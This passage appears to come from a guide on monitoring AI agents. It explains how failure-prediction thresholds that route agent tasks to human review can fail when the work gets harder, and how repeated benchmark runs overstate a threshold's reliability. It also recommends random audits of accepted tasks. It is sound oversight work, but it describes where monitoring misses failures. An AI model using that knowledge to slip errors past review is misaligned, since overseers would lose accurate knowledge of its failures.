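Even a good threshold can fail when the work changes. The predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 had a threshold that flagged 200 of 1,000 tasks when 10% of them failed. If the agent gets harder work and 30% of its tasks fail, but the score distributions for successes and failures stay the same, the AUROC is still 0.85. The threshold now flags 303 tasks, however, which is more than the owner can review. If she could review them all, 14.5% of the remaining tasks would be failures, up from 4.2%. If she reviews only the 200 with the lowest scores, 18.8% of the remaining tasks are failures.

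The ranking itself may also get worse on unfamiliar work, as it did for Ge and colleagues' predictions.

A benchmark with many runs can make a threshold look more trustworthy than it is. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined thresholds for accepting or rejecting runs automatically and leaving the rest to people. One of its collections had 512 runs of web-browsing agents on only 32 tasks, and runs of the same task usually had the same outcome. If each task has m runs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent runs they are worth is

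total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 16 runs per task and a correlation of 0.80 between runs of the same task, 512 runs give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If a threshold made no mistakes, an owner could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below 0.6% with 512 independent runs, but only that it was below 7.4% with 39. Thresholds chosen on such data could exceed the error rate they were meant to guarantee when the researchers drew new samples of tasks. An owner setting a threshold is therefore better off running 500 different tasks once each than 32 tasks 16 times each.

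She also needs to keep checking after the agent is in use. She can't learn how many failures she is accepting from reviewing the flagged tasks, so she has to review a random sample of the accepted ones. In the example of the harder work, she would find about 14 failures in 100 randomly chosen accepted tasks, where she would have expected about four.
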